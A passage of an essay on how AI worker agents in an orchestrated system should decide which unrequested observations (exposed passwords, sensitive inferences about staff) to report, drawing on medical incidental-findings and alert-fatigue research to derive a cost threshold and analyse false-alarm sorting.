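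Nearly all the physicians (99.4%) had seen an incidental finding lead to further care. Of all the physicians, 77% had seen one lead to a new invasive test and 51% to a hospital stay. At least once a month, 31% saw follow-up that found nothing important, and 15% saw follow-up that found something important. Most (87%) said that follow-up had harmed patients, usually through worry, the burden of treatment or its cost.

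Those are percentages of doctors, and they rely on memory, so they can't show how often a given finding matters. Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues (2018) followed individual findings instead in *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*. Radiologists examined research scans of 1,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study, and reported something potentially serious in 179 of them. The finding turned out to be serious in 21 of those 179. Twelve people whose final diagnosis was not serious had an invasive procedure or operation, as did 11 whose diagnosis was serious.

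Almost everyone who replied (98%) was glad to have been told, but their family doctors judged that 41% were worse off overall.

Follow-up costs can be very uneven. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, 15 people had follow-up after a scan, at a median cost of about $871 and an average of $3,389. One person's tests and liver surgery accounted for $39,774 of the $50,836 total. The work that follows reports of exposed passwords could be similarly uneven. Most checks would take a minute, but one might lead a team to replace every password it has.

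### Reports about people

The schedule worker might also read a staff calendar, notice a weekly gap in a lecturer's teaching and infer that the lecturer is having medical treatment. If it reports this, the guess enters the orchestrator's context, the stored transcripts and perhaps a message to the site's owner. This harms the lecturer even if the guess is correct, and checking it would mean prying further.

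The worker can usually report the problem without the inference. For example, "The web folder contains a staff calendar with absences" is enough for the owner to remove the file before Friday.

People also disagree about how much they want to hear about themselves. Of the UK Biobank volunteers with a potentially serious finding, only 37% thought participants should always be told, although nearly all were glad they had been told. A quarter of the volunteers who answered an earlier questionnaire wrongly believed they could choose whether to be told.

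An agent is unlikely to work out such preferences by itself. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants 99 sessions with each of four simulated users who differed in how much explanation and contact they wanted. The assistants' memory systems had limited benefits, and one that helped also applied work preferences to private life and vice versa. The users were based on television characters, so the study reveals little about what real people want. Still, it suggests that the brief should state which personal matters a worker should leave out of its report.

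### A rule for passing an observation on

These costs give a simple test. A worker should pass an observation on when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it matters, L is the loss that a report would avert, and c is the cost of reading and checking it. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold, c / L. Suppose that checking a possible password takes the site's owner two minutes, worth $2, and that a leaked database would cost $2,000. The threshold is 2 / 2,000, or 0.1%, so the worker should report the password even if it is 99% sure that it is a dummy.

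L is often smaller than the whole loss because the owner may not act on the warning. If the owner acts on only half of the warnings, a report averts $1,000 on average and the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If nobody acts, no report is worth sending. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department*, a study of possible tumors found by chance, notes that most of the patients' discharge summaries contained no plan for following up on these findings.

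The check can also cost more than it first appears to, because c includes everything the report sets off. c should be the average cost, not the cost of a typical check, since a few expensive investigations can make up most of the total. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* also counts the value of what else people could have done with the time. If the average check takes an engineer two hours and costs $200, the threshold rises to 10%.

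The rule also applies to each observation separately, so it can exclude weak signs that would matter together, such as the three signs of an intruder.

### A thousand jobs and 128 alerts

A low threshold lets in many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 workers finish their jobs and that ten of them had a real hazard in their files. Workers report 90% of the hazards, and 12% of those with harmless files raise a false alert, the rate that Shin measured for a second model. The result is

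10 × 0.90 = 9 real alerts

990 × 0.12 ≈ 119 false alerts

Only 9 of the 128 alerts, or 7%, are real.

At $2 a check, the owner spends $256 to avert $18,000 in losses. Each alert has a 7% chance of being real, seventy times the chance needed to justify a $2 check, so an owner who stops reading alerts because they are nearly always false will lose money. At $200 a check, the bill is about $25,600, more than the losses averted, so the alerts aren't worth checking. The break-even point is about $141 a check.

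The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common hazards are. If 100 of the 1,000 jobs had a hazard, the same workers would raise 90 real alerts and 108 false ones, so 45% of alerts would be real. Similarly, in medicine, 88% of the potentially serious findings in UK Biobank's volunteers were false alarms, whereas *High Prevalence of New Clinically Significant Findings in Patients With Embolic Stroke* reports only two false alarms among patients who had already had a stroke of unknown cause.

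### Sorting alerts before anyone checks them

Another model could look at each alert first, for a few cents. Suppose that it opens the file, reads the line and passes on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. Leaving out the few dollars that the sort costs, the figures become:

| | Alerts to check | Real hazards among them | Share that are real | Net benefit at $2 a check | Net benefit at $200 a check |
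|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sort | 128 | 9 | 7% | $17,700 | −$7,600 |
| Sort first | 20 | 8.1 | 41% | $16,200 | $12,200 |

Sorting turns a loss into a gain when checks are expensive. When each check costs $2, sorting makes things slightly worse, because it saves about $216 of the owner's time but discards an average of 0.9 hazards worth $2,000 each. With these figures, sorting pays only if a check costs more than about $17, or if 128 messages would make the owner stop reading.

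The calculation also assumes that the sorting model isn't fooled by the same dummy passwords as the worker.

UK Biobank sorts findings this way. The radiographers who take the scans don't search for disease, but they flag anything worrying they happen to notice, and a radiologist then checks it. Gibson and colleagues tested this on the same 1,000 volunteers. The radiographers flagged 66 people and the radiologists confirmed 18, of whom five had a serious condition. The radiologists' check raised the share known to be serious from 8% of the flags to 28% of the confirmed findings, but it could not recover the other 16 people with serious conditions, because the radiographers had never flagged them.

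An orchestrator can sort alerts itself or give the job to a fresh worker that has been told the larger goal. The sorter first merges duplicates and records every source, because repeated alerts made clinicians less responsive. It can then remove alerts that the orchestrator's information shows to be harmless, read the cited line for each of the rest, and forward those that pass the threshold.

Minor alerts can wait until the end of the job. A doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained why they dismissed a prompt that appeared when they opened a patient's record: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". An orchestrator in the middle of repairing a schedule doesn't need to hear about an unused account, but it should hear immediately about a password in files it is about to publish.

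Unchecked alerts should stay in a separate file until they have all been sorted. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a compliance system in which one agent put dozens of false detections into the agents' shared context. Removing only some of them afterwards may not help much. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the first few misleading passages cause most of the harm and that accuracy recovers only when nearly all of them are gone. Deletion can also remove relevant text along with the noise, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out.

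### Who should set the threshold

The worker can estimate p, but it often lacks the facts that determine L. If the web folder will stay on a private server, a password that three colleagues could see might put only $20 at risk, and the threshold for reporting it is 10%. If the folder goes public on Friday, the threshold is 0.1%. A worker that sees a 5% chance of a real password should report it only if the folder is going public. Because the worker may not know whether it is, the orchestrator, or the person who gave the orchestrator the job, should choose the threshold.

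Staff in the Swedish emergency departments said that alarm limits should suit each patient but that people rarely changed them. A single standing instruction for all workers will have the same weakness.

Whoever sets the threshold also has to count the problems that go unreported because of it. Paine and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which lowering the alarm limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but the patients also had more episodes of truly low oxygen.

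No one can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance by looking at a configuration file, so an orchestrator shouldn't put such numbers in a brief. For a threshold that low, it can write "report any password unless you can show it is harmless". For a 10% threshold, it can ask for only those passwords that appear to be in use.

### When a worker should just answer the question

For many routine jobs, it is better for workers to report only what was requested. Anthropic recommends isolating a worker when its subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant, and the criteria for what to extract are clear. An order lookup is one example. Suppose a company runs 10,000 lookups a day, one record has a problem that would cost $200 if missed, and workers raise false alerts on 1% of the rest. The company would have to check about 101 alerts to find the problem. If each check costs $5, it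 would spend about $505 to save $200.

Workers also do better to leave out unrequested findings when someone else is assigned to look for them. If 50 workers are going to read the same folder, the orchestrator can have one other reader search it once for anything surprising, while the 50 keep to their assignments. Asking all 50 to report surprises would produce up to 50 copies of the same warning.

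The best argument for leaving findings unreported comes from UK Biobank, which kept its narrow flagging system although it missed 16 of the 21 serious conditions. Gibson and colleagues reason that a volunteer whose disease goes unnoticed is no worse off than before the scan, while a false alarm can lead to worry, tests and surgery that the person would otherwise have avoided. They also point out that the benefit of finding these diseases early is uncertain. Keeping the narrow system is reasonable for healthy volunteers in a research study, but even UK Biobank did not tell its radiographers to ignore what they noticed.

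The argument is weaker when the job creates the danger. When an orchestrator is about to publish a private folder, a database password in it becomes a serious risk, and a worker that doesn't report it leaves the site's owner worse off than if nobody had started the job. The same applies when an agent is about to send a payment or delete old records.

A team that doesn't ask workers to report the problems they notice also stops learning how common those problems are, though its decision depends on that rate. It can ask one worker in fifty to report everything and have someone check those reports. If they show a problem in one of every 500 records looked up, the team should start asking every worker to report.
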